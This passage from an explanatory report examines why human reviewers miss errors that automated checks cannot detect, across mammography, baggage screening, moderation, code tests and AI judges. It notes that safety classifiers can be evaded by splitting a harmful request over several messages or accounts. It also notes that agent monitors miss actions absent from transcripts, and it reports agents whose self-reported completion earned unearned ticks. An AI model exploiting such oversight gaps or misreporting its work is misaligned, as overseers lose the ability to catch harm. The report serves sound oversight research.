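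This holds only if the two searches are separate. Suppose instead that the reviewer searches the whole item for both kinds of error at once, at a cost of a sixtieth of a pound per second, and each second finds a sixtieth of the errors that remain. Without any search, the expected loss is £6 for an unchecked item (£2 from A errors and £4 from B errors) and £4.14 for a passed one. The reviewer should stop when the share of errors still unfound, multiplied by that loss, falls to £1, which leaves 17% of errors unfound in unchecked items and 24% in passed ones. A rational reviewer would then miss more B errors because of the verifier, even though the chance of a B error has hardly changed.

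If reviewers find slightly fewer of the errors that an automated check cannot detect, the cause may be that they cannot look for those errors without also looking for the ones it can detect, rather than carelessness. In that case, searching for each kind of error separately would help more than telling reviewers to be more vigilant.

However, people do not seem to closely follow the rule, which gives equal weight to how likely an error is and how much harm it does. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* set the two against each other by making rare targets more valuable. Higher rewards helped people find rare targets faster and more accurately, but a target's frequency influenced their search more than its value. How far this departs from the rule depends on the size of the rewards, but the stronger influence of frequency is worrying for errors that are rare and very harmful.

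Cymek's students also did not behave like people who had decided to save effort. By the last part of the session, they had seen the robot mark 72 defects and had no sign that it had missed any. A statistician who began with no opinion about the robot would put its chance of missing the next defect at 1 in 74, and a rational inspector would have spent much less time on each board. The students spent as long as those working alone and found fewer defects. They may have saved mental effort that the time measurements did not capture, but someone who had chosen to check less would presumably have saved time as well.

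At least part of people's reliance on an automated aid seems to be outside their deliberate control. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that a mild warning about the aid's faults changed little. Explicitly telling people not to use the aid reduced both misses and false alarms when the cue was wrong, but when cancers were rarer it reduced only the false alarms. In every experiment, people still made more errors when the cue was wrong.

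### Data that could separate the explanations

All of these explanations predict more missed errors, so counts of misses cannot distinguish between them. This limitation applies to the recall decisions in the ImageChecker studies, the missed events in the flight-monitoring experiment and the hit rates from airports. Questionnaires about trust are little more useful. In the miscue experiment, groups that missed different numbers of knives gave the detector similar ratings.

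Researchers could learn more about why people miss these errors by analysing existing recordings error by error. Cymek and colleagues have published their data, and the mouse recordings should show whether each student uncovered the five unmarked defects and for how long. If a student never uncovered a defect, that would support narrowed search, whereas if the student uncovered it but did not mark it, that would point to inattention or explaining away. Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking recordings could answer the same question for the cancers that readers found alone but missed six weeks later with AI. If a reader looked at the cancer for as long both times, they probably noticed it and then discounted it.

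Response times are a rougher test of whether people stop searching early. Airport screeners were no faster with a detector, which is evidence against this. But they may have spent less of the same few seconds looking for knives and more looking for explosives, and only a record of where they looked could show that.

Reanalyzing existing data cannot isolate the effects of shared responsibility or of mistaken beliefs about what the check covers, because nobody varied either one. Isolating these effects requires new experiments.

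### Whether expertise protects

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. In their review, practice did not overcome complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the low-prevalence effect also occurs in trained radiologists and American airport screeners. In the ImageChecker trial, the tool seemed to worsen the most discriminating readers' performance on difficult cancers, although luck may explain part of that result.

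Very experienced radiologists did, however, resist the wrong grades in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment better than inexperienced ones, and experienced airport screeners detected bombs well without any aid. These experts did better largely because they were more skilled at the task. They could recognise a bomb or a cancer without help, so they could compare the machine's output with their own judgement. But experts may still not use that skill on an item that has already passed a check.

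Skill is also of limited help in noticing things one is not looking for. In one experiment, 20 of 24 radiologists searching lung scans for nodules failed to notice an inserted picture of a gorilla. Untrained people did worse, which suggested that expertise gives some protection. Orenstein's *The Gorilla in the Room* describes a University of Utah follow-up that replaced the gorilla with an abnormality radiologists ought to find. Fifty radiologists examined chest scans for lung cancer, and the last scan contained a breast tumour about nine centimetres across. Two-thirds did not report it, and experience did not predict which radiologists did.

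The task had narrowed the radiologists' search, much as a verifier's marks might, although no automated aid was involved. When the researchers asked another 30 radiologists to look for a broader range of abnormalities, only one missed the tumour.

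## People reviewing what AI classifiers have passed

Most of the evidence on over-reliance comes from studies of radiologists, baggage screeners and students in simulators. Online platforms and AI companies now combine automated checks with human review on a much larger scale, for posts, chatbot answers, code and the actions of AI systems. The automated check is often a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories such as "threat" and "no threat".

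### What each kind of check leaves out

A content-moderation filter scores each post for the kinds of harm its developers labelled in the training examples, such as threats or nudity, and flags posts that score above a threshold. If no label covers investment fraud, a fraudulent post can score low on all of them and pass.

AI companies run safety classifiers on the messages people send to a chatbot and on its answers. A classifier that scores each message alone cannot detect harm that comes from a combination of messages. Someone who wants instructions for making a poison could ask six ordinary-looking chemistry questions, and all six would pass. A classifier that scored the whole conversation could detect this, unless the person spread the questions over several accounts.

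A language model can also act as a judge, which reads another model's output and returns a verdict. A judge that receives a summary without the original document cannot detect a missing fact. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tests five kinds of remedy for missed omissions in judges of AI-written clinical notes, including new prompts and more votes per note. Each remedy changed how readily the judge flagged notes, but none made it good at distinguishing notes with an omission from notes without one.

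The usual verifier for program code is a test suite, which runs the code on chosen inputs and checks the results against the expected ones. It misses any fault that nobody wrote a test for, so it can pass working code that other programmers cannot follow. Mathematical proof checkers are much stricter, but they cannot detect that a theorem has been mistranslated. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, work with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean rejects invalid proofs, but an AI system translating a textbook theorem into Lean may change a sign or add contradictory assumptions and still produce a statement that it can prove.

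People who oversee AI systems often have no more evidence than the verifier had. For example, AI agents, which carry out tasks by browsing websites or running commands, often work under a monitor that reads a transcript of their actions. If an agent schedules a program that later deletes files, the transcript won't show the deletion. The monitor may therefore pass the run, and a person who reads the same transcript may too.

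### One moderation queue, step by step

Suppose a platform receives 50,000 posts a day, of which 500 are abusive and 100 promote investment scams. Its classifier has a label for abuse but none for scams. It flags 90% of the abusive posts and, by mistake, 2% of all other posts.

The classifier therefore flags 1,440 posts, of which 450 are abusive and 990 are not. Two of the 990 promote scams. Moderators open every flagged post and record on a form whether it is abusive. They answer correctly each time, so they remove the 450 abusive posts and release the rest. Both scams go back online because the form has no box for fraud, and the platform's records now show that a person approved them.

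The other 48,560 posts pass, including 50 abusive posts and 98 scams. The moderators have time to open 500 of the posts that passed. This time they can remove anything harmful, and they recognise every harmful post they open. The table compares three ways of choosing the 500, assuming that half of the abusive posts that passed scored just below the threshold and that users report 500 passed posts, including 10 abusive ones and 20 scams.

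| Which passed posts the moderators open | Abusive posts found | Scams found |
|---|---|---|
| A random 500 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The 500 with the highest abuse scores | 25 | 1 |
| The 500 that users reported | 10 | 20 |

Choosing posts to review by their abuse score finds 50 times as many abusive posts as choosing at random, but no more scams, because the score carries no information about fraud. Only the user reports turn up many scams, but people who have fallen for a scam don't report it.

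Careless moderators would make little difference in the first two rows. If they trusted the classifier and overlooked half of the scams they opened, the platform would miss one more scam every two days, while about 97 a day would reach users because nobody opened them. At an airport, where a screener looks at every bag, the main danger is a hasty look, but on this platform it is the managers' decision to treat unflagged posts as safe enough to leave unread.

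A moderator may open the right post and still miss the problem. Suppose 40 accounts each send the same person the words "still watching". The classifier scores each message alone and passes all 40. A moderator who opens one of them sees two harmless-looking words, and can recognise the campaign only if the screen also shows the other 39.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in the US food-assistance programme, also shows how much results can depend on which cases people review. When staff reviewed only the cases that an AI system flagged, 17 jurisdictions met the target if the system flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, and 21 did if it flagged all of them. When staff also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, the numbers rose to 25 and 27. Adding ordinary reviews therefore helped more than making the system flag every error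 it could detect. However, flagged cases received no ordinary review afterwards, so any error that staff failed to correct when a case was flagged went uncorrected. These results depend on assumptions about how well staff work, not on observations of real reviewers.

### Experiments with people who see an AI's verdict

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people find errors in the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants gave the agent tasks and could follow its steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six runs, the agent could not find a youth price and estimated one. Only three participants noticed,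 and none of them reached the right answer.

In the second study, participants judged an agent's finished runs using three kinds of summary. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each kind of summary was used for different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

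The researchers then built the checklist into a new interface and tested it against the existing one with 12 new participants. Each person judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. In the new interface, a green tick was meant to show that the agent had met a requirement. The researchers placed the ticks by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete also got a tick.

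Accuracy was 73% with the old interface and 77% with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of the 48 made with each. Readers can use the published percentages and averages to work out which judgements differed.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
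| Average confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Participants accepted the same number of wrong answers with the new interface as with the old one. When they found an error, they took 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

The change in confidence could matter more in practice. With the old interface, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so a manager could have sent low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. That difference disappeared with the new interface, so the same rule would no longer pick out the mistakes.

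That conclusion rests on 11 accepted errors per interface, and the 95% confidence interval for the rise in confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations. The new interface also added highlights, links and a list of assumptions, so the ticks may not be the cause, although Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the ticks contributed. One participant complained that the agent seemed completely certain of every tick. Participants could check individual facts but had no good way to tell whether the agent's search was complete.

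In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers checked 120 AI-generated, 15-second advertisements made by their own organisation, and saw the faults that AI judges had listed. They accepted 75% of the findings about how a product looked. When reviewers labelled ads without seeing the judges' findings, their labels supported only 46% of such findings. If the judging was equally precise in both cases and the labels were right, at least 29 of every 100 such findings were mistakes that the reviewers accepted. The paper says that the study could not determine how much of the acceptance was over-trust. One of the two unaided reviewers also marked far fewer scenes than the other, so they may have overlooked real faults.

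With the findings on screen, that reviewer marked 59% of scenes, close to the 64% that colleagues marked on the same ads. Two reviewers who follow the same list will tend to miss the same unlisted faults, so their agreement can overstate how much protection the second one adds. The reviewers still found most of the problems with the scripts without the judges' help.

People are not always good at finding errors in AI-written text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. The LLM judges were especially poor at detecting omissions. If both results hold for the same kind of document, physicians would miss omissions about as often as factual errors,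 so even at this modest detection rate they would catch some of the omissions that the judge missed.

None of these experiments isolates a category of error that the classifier cannot detect. Researchers could do so with the moderation queue by planting scams among posts that an abuse classifier had passed and showing the classifier's result to only half of the moderators.

### Code that passes its tests

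It is easy to see what test suites miss, because experienced programmers can explain why they would reject code that passed. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent built on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed tests written by the projects' own programmers 38% of the time. The researchers inspected 15 of its solutions, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to use.

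| Fault | Solutions that failed the tests (11) | Solutions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests supplied with the code | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing solutions were much less likely than failing ones to have a wrong main function, but the other faults were about as common in both groups. Bayes' rule predicts this for errors outside a verifier's scope when they occur independently of the errors inside it. Four passing solutions are too few to rule out moderate differences. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing solution usable, about a third of the time the original programmers took to do the whole task.

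METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) repeats the comparison with better judges. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project's code, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that grades code with automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether an AI system or a person had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI approval rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%.

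After this adjustment, the tests still gave scores about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers did, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. This gap affects claims about how capable the models are. By one rough estimate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person 50 minutes if success means passing the tests, but only on eight-minute tasks if it means the maintainers would accept the change.

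The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests did not examine. They rejected others because the code did not solve the problem, a failure the tests were meant to detect. The 24-point gap therefore includes both problems outside the tests' scope and problems the tests should have caught.

METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed automated tests, but the maintainers still rejected many of them. Reviewers can evidently reject changes that pass the tests when their job includes judging qualities the tests do not cover. Knowing that the changes had passed may still have made the maintainers less likely to notice broken code. Measuring that effect would require a second group of maintainers who did not know the test results. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2025, and more recent agents may produce a different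 mix of faults.

### When the reviewer is a language model

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models the role of reviewer, which people usually hold. Each model read C and C++ functions, along with notes from a static analyser (a program that examines code without running it), and decided whether the functions had a security fault. The researchers altered the notes to see how the models responded to false ones.

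The researchers used pairs of functions, one faulty and the other a version that a programmer had repaired, usually by adding a safety check. For faulty functions, they used a false assurance that the missing check was there, and for repaired functions, a false alarm that the new check was missing. Anyone could refute either one by reading the function. They compared each false note with true notes about the same operations.

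The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the faulty functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. False alarms raised its accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, the opposite of what an attacker would want. When a note falsely claimed that a check was missing, the model typically looked at the relevant line and found the check. It disputed the note in 80% of its answers to false alarms but only 28% of those to false assurances.

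Some models call nearly every function faulty, which leaves a false alarm little room to change their verdicts. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved a model towards the note's own claim:

shift from assurances = P("safe", given a false assurance) − P("safe", given true notes)

shift from alarms = P("faulty", given a false alarm) − P("faulty", given true notes)

The researchers predicted in advance that false assurances would shift verdicts more than false alarms would, and then tested seven new models. False assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 0.11 on average, while false alarms moved them away from "faulty" by 0.06. The average difference between the shifts was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). For two of the seven models, the detection rate fell by 19 percentage points when they read false assurances. Another model, which called almost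 every function faulty, hardly responded to either kind of note.

To test whether false assurances are harder to refute, since showing that a check is absent means reading everything, the researchers asked deepseek-chat to examine each claim separately. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so its failures during the audits came mostly from not checking the claims. False assurances were still harder to refute. In 57 pairs of functions with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false assurance in 36 pairs and every false alarm in 48.

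A false assurance is more than a pass because it is a specific untrue statement, and a reviewer who accepts it makes a commission error. In another of Liu and Gao's conditions, which is closer to a miscue, the analyser raised true concerns about other parts of the function but gave no note on the part that mattered. For the two models tested, this changed overall accuracy by at most one percentage point compared with no notes. That average covers faulty and repaired functions, so a loss on one could have cancelled a gain on the other.

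A reviewer's belief about the error rate also matters. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-written financial briefs and could look up the true figures one line at a time. When the researchers told it that 3% of the figures were wrong, rather than the true 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief than when it had the correct rate. Checking less was a sensible response to that information, and the harm came from the false rate. The paper notes that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people.

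### Errors that two models share

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured how often one model accepts another's wrong answers. A small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, judged solutions to school mathematics problems without seeing the correct answers. It accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from the smallest model tested and 55% of those from a model 28 times as large.

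Rajput and colleagues call this share the verifier's blind spot. It is the miss rate on all wrong answers, including in-scope misses. Most of the missed errors were probably in scope, since the verifier's task was to find wrong solutions of any kind. The larger model made fewer mistakes, but they were more convincing. The models each gave between about 70 and about 170 wrong answers out of 300. If the larger model gave the fewest and the smallest model gave the most, gpt-4o-mini passed about 39 wrong answers from the larger model and about 20 from the smallest.

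A stronger verifier missed far fewer errors but raised more false alarms. On harder problems, gpt-4.1 accepted about 5% of the wrong answers, compared with 42% for gpt-4o-mini. But gpt-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it rejected roughly one in seven correct answers.

Rajput and colleagues attribute the rise with model size to the subtlety of the errors. They separately argue that models with similar training will accept the same wrong answers, which would make the covariance in the joint-failure formula positive, but their experiments did not measure this.

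Mei and Douglas's results leave the same question open. They collected 471 mathematical statements in Lean, 289 of them wrong. The model GPT-5.5 accepted 28 of the wrong statements and Opus 4.6 accepted 72. Based on these totals alone, the number of wrong statements that both models accepted could be anywhere from 0 to 28.

Mei and Douglas mainly added different kinds of checks to catch more of the wrong statements. One translates the Lean statement back into English before a model compares it with the original. Another calculates both sides of an equation at sample points, and a third looks for theorems that are true only for trivial reasons, such as contradictory assumptions. With these checks, wrong statements made up 4.8% of what the system accepted, compared with 15.7% for GPT-5.5 alone.

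The added checks caught about 23 of the 28 wrong statements that GPT-5.5 had accepted, but also flagged about 50 of the 150 correct ones. On a set of undergraduate problems, they caught about 12 of 26 wrong statements and flagged 11 of 150 correct ones. The numerical check suits equations between functions, which may be why it helped more with the first set. It misses a statement that is false only at a few isolated points unless the program happens to sample one of them.

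### Training on a verifier's decisions

Developers can also use a verifier's decisions to train the model it checks. Rajput and colleagues analyse a system in which a cheap model answers questions and a verifier accepts or rejects each answer. A stronger model replaces the rejected answers, and the developers train the cheap model on the replacements. The stronger model never corrects the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. If the developers also train the cheap model on its accepted answers, those mistakes become training examples.

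Let q be the share of the cheap model's answers that are wrong, and β the share of those that the verifier accepts. Then:

share of wrong answers that users receive = q × β + errors in the teacher's replacements

The paper conjectures that training on the corrections removes the errors the verifier detects but leaves q × β near its starting value. Users would then keep receiving errors at about that rate, however long the training lasted. General improvement in the cheap model may also fix some undetected errors, which would make the starting value an upper estimate.

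The researchers could not test this central claim on real language models, because the training made the cheap model worse in every version they tried. They did confirm one related prediction. As the model got worse, the verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. This result comes from a single training run, and the path could differ in another, but the gap is large.

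They tested the other predictions in a simulation with a simple classification task. At the start, 43.8% of answers were wrong and the verifier accepted 76.4% of those, so users received wrong answers 33.4% of the time.

| Training in the simulation | Final share of wrong answers that users receive |
|---|---|
| None | 33.4% |
| On corrections and accepted answers | 29.6% |
| On corrections only | 24.9% |
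| On every answer, with a perfect verifier | 0% |

Training on corrections removed about a quarter of the errors that the verifier had accepted. Training on accepted answers as well was worse than training on corrections alone, but it did not make the model worse than it was at the start, though the researchers had thought it might. The final error rate was higher when the verifier missed more errors, and it fell when the researchers added more verifiers or checked randomly chosen answers against the truth.

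These results show that the argument is consistent, but not that the effect is large in practice. The simulated verifier accepted everything in a fixed region of the problem, so some errors were almost certain to remain. It is still unproven whether a real model that improves through such training would keep its undetected errors or lose most of them as it became more capable.

### How far the screening results carry over

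The conditions that made screeners and radiologists miss errors are also present in AI oversight. Serious errors are usually rare among passed items. In the hypothetical moderation queue, about 0.3% of passed posts are harmful, close to the 0.4% of women in a screening population who have breast cancer. The check gives no alert when it passes an item, and most passes are correct. It is therefore reasonable to expect people who review AI outputs to find fewer of the errors that a classifier missed. The studies of agents and advertisements are too small to confirm this or to estimate the size of the effect.

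In the airport study, an explosives detector that raised no alarm had no measurable effect on how well screeners detected guns and knives. That result is a poor guide to how reviewers handle harms that an AI classifier cannot detect, because the screeners knew exactly what the detector left to them and had trained to recognise it. A moderator can be told just as clearly to look for scams once somebody has identified scams as a gap. But nobody can list every harm that an abuse classifier has no label for, and "look for anything else that is wrong" gives a reviewer little to search for.

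What counts as an error may also be less clear than in baggage screening, where everyone agrees that a knife does not belong in a cabin bag. The maintainers in METR's comparison rejected almost a third of the human-written changes their own projects had once accepted, and users of Magentic-UI revised their idea of a correct answer while the agent was working. In such work, the measured miss rate depends partly on whose standard the researchers apply.

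Reviewers of AI outputs may also get less feedback than people in screening. Airport screeners learn about some of their misses from test images, and breast screeners from interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. A platform's users complain when a moderator wrongly removes their posts, but a moderator who passes a harmful post may never find out if everyone else overlooks it too. Reviewers who hear only about wrong removals have a reason to become more lenient.

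Finally, a reviewer's experience with one model's output may be a poor guide to the next model's. When developers replace a chatbot, the errors change even if the classifier checking for them does not, whereas breast cancer stays the same when mammography software changes. In the mathematics experiment, the same verifier missed 12% of one model's wrong answers and 55% of another's.

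## Ways to keep reviewers checking what the verifier cannot

Researchers have tried several ways of making people rely less on an automated check, but nearly always with errors the check was built to find. Results on items the check left unmarked are the best guide to whether a remedy might also help with errors it cannot detect, because most of those errors reach the reviewer unmarked.

### Judging before seeing the verifier's output

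A verifier cannot influence a judgement the reviewer has already recorded. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration requires mammogram readers to examine the films before they look at a detection tool's marks, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. The paper also tests this order with 20 young adults who had no medical training.

Each participant searched 1,000 mammograms in each of two sessions, and one image in ten contained a cancer. In one session, any red box marking a suspicious area appeared with the image. In the other, participants first answered without a box, then saw the image again with any box and answered a second time. Of the 100 cancers, 60 had a box in the right place, 20 had one in the wrong place, and 20 had none.

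Participants missed 21% of cancers when they answered before seeing the box and 29% when the box appeared at once. False alarms did not differ significantly. The improvement came from cancers with a misplaced box. Answering first made no significant difference to cancers without a box, and it made participants miss more of the correctly marked ones (11% against 6%), perhaps because they stuck to their first answer.

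The overall gain may also be smaller than it looks. If the averages give equal weight to the three groups of cancers, as the paper's main statistical test does, the figures imply only about three fewer misses per 100 cancers, because most of the cancers were correctly marked. With a more accurate aid, the method could do harm. If the aid marked 90% of cancers correctly, a miss rate 5 points higher on those would mean 4.5 more missed cancers per 100. To offset that, the method would have to cut the miss rate on the remaining 10% by 45 points.

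People may also search less carefully the first time if they know that help is coming. The paper cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of the image before seeing the tool's marks than they did when they had no tool.

Letting people decide when to consult the aid worked less well. In another experiment in the same paper, participants could open the aid's output after answering, and did so for 34% of images. They opened it about as often for healthy images as for images with a cancer, so they could not tell when they needed it. They missed 32% of cancers, against 26% when the output appeared automatically, but their false alarm rate was lower, at 17% against 30%. Many participants rushed, and the researcher discarded 14% of the responses, nearly all because they took less than a fifth of a second.

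Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested interfaces that make people think before they can accept an AI's suggestion, an approach they call cognitive forcing. In their online experiment with 199 people, one version asked for a decision before showing the suggestion, another showed it only on request, and another made people wait for it. Taken together, these versions led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when the interface simply showed the suggestion and an explanation. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

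Those were commission errors, in which people followed bad advice. When a verifier passes an item without comment, there is no advice to resist, so the interface would have to make reviewers record a judgement on every passed item, which would take far more time than doing so only for flagged ones. For blind categories, the most plausible benefit of answering first is protection against miscues. A screener who has already answered "is there a gun or knife?" cannot be distracted by a red frame that appears afterwards. None of the airport experiments tested this.

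### Warnings and the wording of a pass

Warnings take less effort, but in the framing experiments described earlier, telling people to ignore the aid's marks reduced misses only where a mark was in the wrong place. For cancers without any mark, people given this instruction did no better than people told to use the marks. The benefit for misplaced marks was also statistically weak (p = 0.04). And because the comparison group was encouraged to rely on the aid, that encouragement, rather than the warning, may explain some of the difference.

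Warning reviewers about what a verifier does not check may work better than warning them that it can make mistakes, because a warning like "this detector does not look for knives" applies to every bag. None of the experiments described here compared the two kinds of warning.

The wording of the aid's output may matter too. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the box on the image with a text message beside it. Their 152 participants each saw 300 mammograms, 30 of them with a cancer. The aid correctly flagged 20 of those 30 and wrongly flagged 90 of the 270 healthy images. Each of four groups saw a different pair of messages.

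| Group | Message when the aid suspected cancer | Message when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancer Present | None |
| 2 | Cancer Likely | None |
| 3 | Cancer Present | Cancer Absent |
| 4 | Cancer Likely | Cancer Not Likely |

Group 1 missed the fewest cancers overall, and the groups did not differ significantly in false alarms. When every image carried a message, people missed more cancers, and their miss rates differed more between cancers the aid had passed and those it had flagged. An explicit all-clear seems to reassure people more than no message does.

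The evidence is modest. Patterson and Kunar had no group that worked without the aid, so they could not measure how many cancers any of the messages caused people to miss. The four groups came from separate experiments, and the difference in overall misses had a p value of 0.02. Definite wording widened the gap, but the group that saw the definite message "Cancer Present" had the fewest misses, so a wide gap is not always a sign of harm.

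These results are a reason not to use a green tick or the word "clear" when a verifier cannot detect a whole category of target. A message such as "no explosives found" is at least accurate about what the software checked. People may still read any reassuring message as covering the whole bag, which an experiment could test by including some targets that the software does not check for.

### Practice with failures, and accountability

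People may take an automated aid's failures more seriously after experiencing some. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had experienced wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the relevant information before acting on the aid's advice, though still less than they needed to.

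This training dealt with wrong advice. Training for errors that the verifier cannot detect would use examples that it always passes. Screeners would practise on bags containing a knife that the verifier had not marked with a red frame, and moderators on scams that an abuse classifier had let through, with feedback each time. This could teach reviewers what the verifier doesn't check and what those errors look like. The practice would mostly take trainers' time, and its effect may fade over months in which the verifier appears to make no mistakes.

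Holding people accountable for their results can also reduce their errors. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students in a simulated flight task made fewer omission and commission errors when told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An earlier experiment by Mosier and colleagues with professional pilots found that accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but they may already have been more careful.

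Reviewers can be held accountable only for errors that someone discovers. For example, if managers learn only about abusive posts that moderators miss and harmless posts they wrongly remove, making moderators more accountable will shift their effort toward avoiding those two mistakes and away from catching scams.

### A separate search for what the verifier cannot detect

Reviewers could also search separately for B errors, the kind the verifier cannot detect. In the 10,000-item example, a one-minute search of each item costs £1 and finds 80% of B errors. Searching all 9,905 passed items would cost £9,905 and find 16 of the 20 B errors, saving £32,000 at £2,000 per error. The verifier has already removed most A errors, so reviewers could stop searching passed items for those and offset much of this cost.

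None of the experiments described here tested a separate search alongside a verifier. The closest evidence comes from the chest-scan study, in which radiologists rarely missed the breast tumour when researchers asked them to look for a broader range of abnormalities. This suggests that naming more of the targets can greatly reduce misses, at least for an obvious target.

An organisation could go further and give the search for errors the verifier cannot detect to someone who never sees its output, so that neither a mark nor the lack of one could influence that person. Sharing a task can make people try less hard, but here each reviewer would be the only one looking for a particular kind of error. This would require a second person's time on every item.

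Reviewers cannot search directly for a kind of gap that nobody has identified yet, but they may find it by trying to use the item for its purpose. For example, a reviewer who follows one class through a school timetable hour by hour will notice a missing lunch break, even if nobody put lunch on a checklist.

### Acting on flags without asking the reviewer

Huegli and colleagues propose that every bag that sets off an explosives alarm should go straight to secondary inspection, without first asking the screener whether the alarm is right. In their 2022 experiment, with electronic devices in trays, screeners missed 7.4 of 16 bombs on average, and the detector had marked 5.0 of the bombs they missed. If every alarm had led to a search that found the bomb, the average number missed would have fallen to 2.4.

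The proposal would make more passengers wait. Screeners in that experiment wrongly rejected about 31 of the 336 trays that contained nothing prohibited, including four of the 34 with a false alarm. If all 34 went to secondary inspection and screeners treated the other trays as before, the number wrongly rejected would rise to about 61. The proposal becomes impractical where false alarms are more common. ImageChecker marked most healthy women's films, so a clinic could not recall every woman whose films had a mark.

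The change could also help screeners find knives. The airport would no longer need to show them the red frames, so a frame around a harmless object could not distract them from a knife. But screeners would still have to inspect the X-ray image of every bag, including those sent to secondary inspection, because a test for traces of explosives does not find knives. The airport would also have to decide whether screeners must still look for bombs in bags without an alarm, because if nobody did, any bombs the detector missed would get through.

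### Planted errors

To learn whether any of these measures works in daily use, an organisation has to know what its reviewers miss. One method is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers find, as airports do with test images of prohibited items. The result depends on which errors the organisation plants.

Suppose a supervisor plants 200 errors of each kind among the items in the earlier example. The verifier flags 95% of the A errors and none of the B errors, and reviewers catch every flagged error. The table compares a relaxed reviewer, who finds half the errors in items the verifier passed, with a careful one, who finds 80%.

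| Planted errors | Flagged by the verifier | Found by the relaxed reviewer | Found by the careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 A errors | 190 | 195 (97.5%) | 198 (99%) |
| 200 B errors | 0 | 100 (50%) | 160 (80%) |

A supervisor who planted only A errors would see scores of 97.5% and 99% and conclude that both reviewers were doing well, even if neither ever found a B error. Even for A errors, the scores mostly measure the verifier, because it flags 190 of the 200. Planting both kinds solves the problem only if the supervisor reports the results separately, since a combined score of 74% for the relaxed reviewer would not show which kind that reviewer misses more often.

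The planted items should go through the verifier first, so that reviewers see its usual output. If the supervisor also hides that output for a random half of the B errors, comparing the two halves shows how much the verifier affects reviewers.

Planting more errors might also make reviewers more alert by making errors more common, but search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues suggest that adding errors of one type would not help people find rare errors of another type.

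Planted errors measure only how well reviewers detect the kinds of error that someone planted, as Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. A larger sample does not remove this limit, because nobody can plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of.

### How large a random audit has to be

A random audit can turn up errors of kinds that nobody anticipated. Experts re-examine a random sample of passed items without relying on the verifier. The difficulty is the size of the sample. If 20 of the 9,905 passed items contain a B error, the chance that n random draws include at least one is:

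P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 20 ÷ 9,905)ⁿ

The chance of finding at least one B error reaches 95% when n is about 1,480. The formula fits a continuing stream of items with the same error rate. If auditors sample from the single batch without picking any item twice, about 1,380 are enough. Both figures assume that auditors recognise every B error they see. If they miss some, they need a larger sample.

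| Share of B errors that auditors recognise | Sample from a continuing stream | Sample from the single batch |
|---|---|---|
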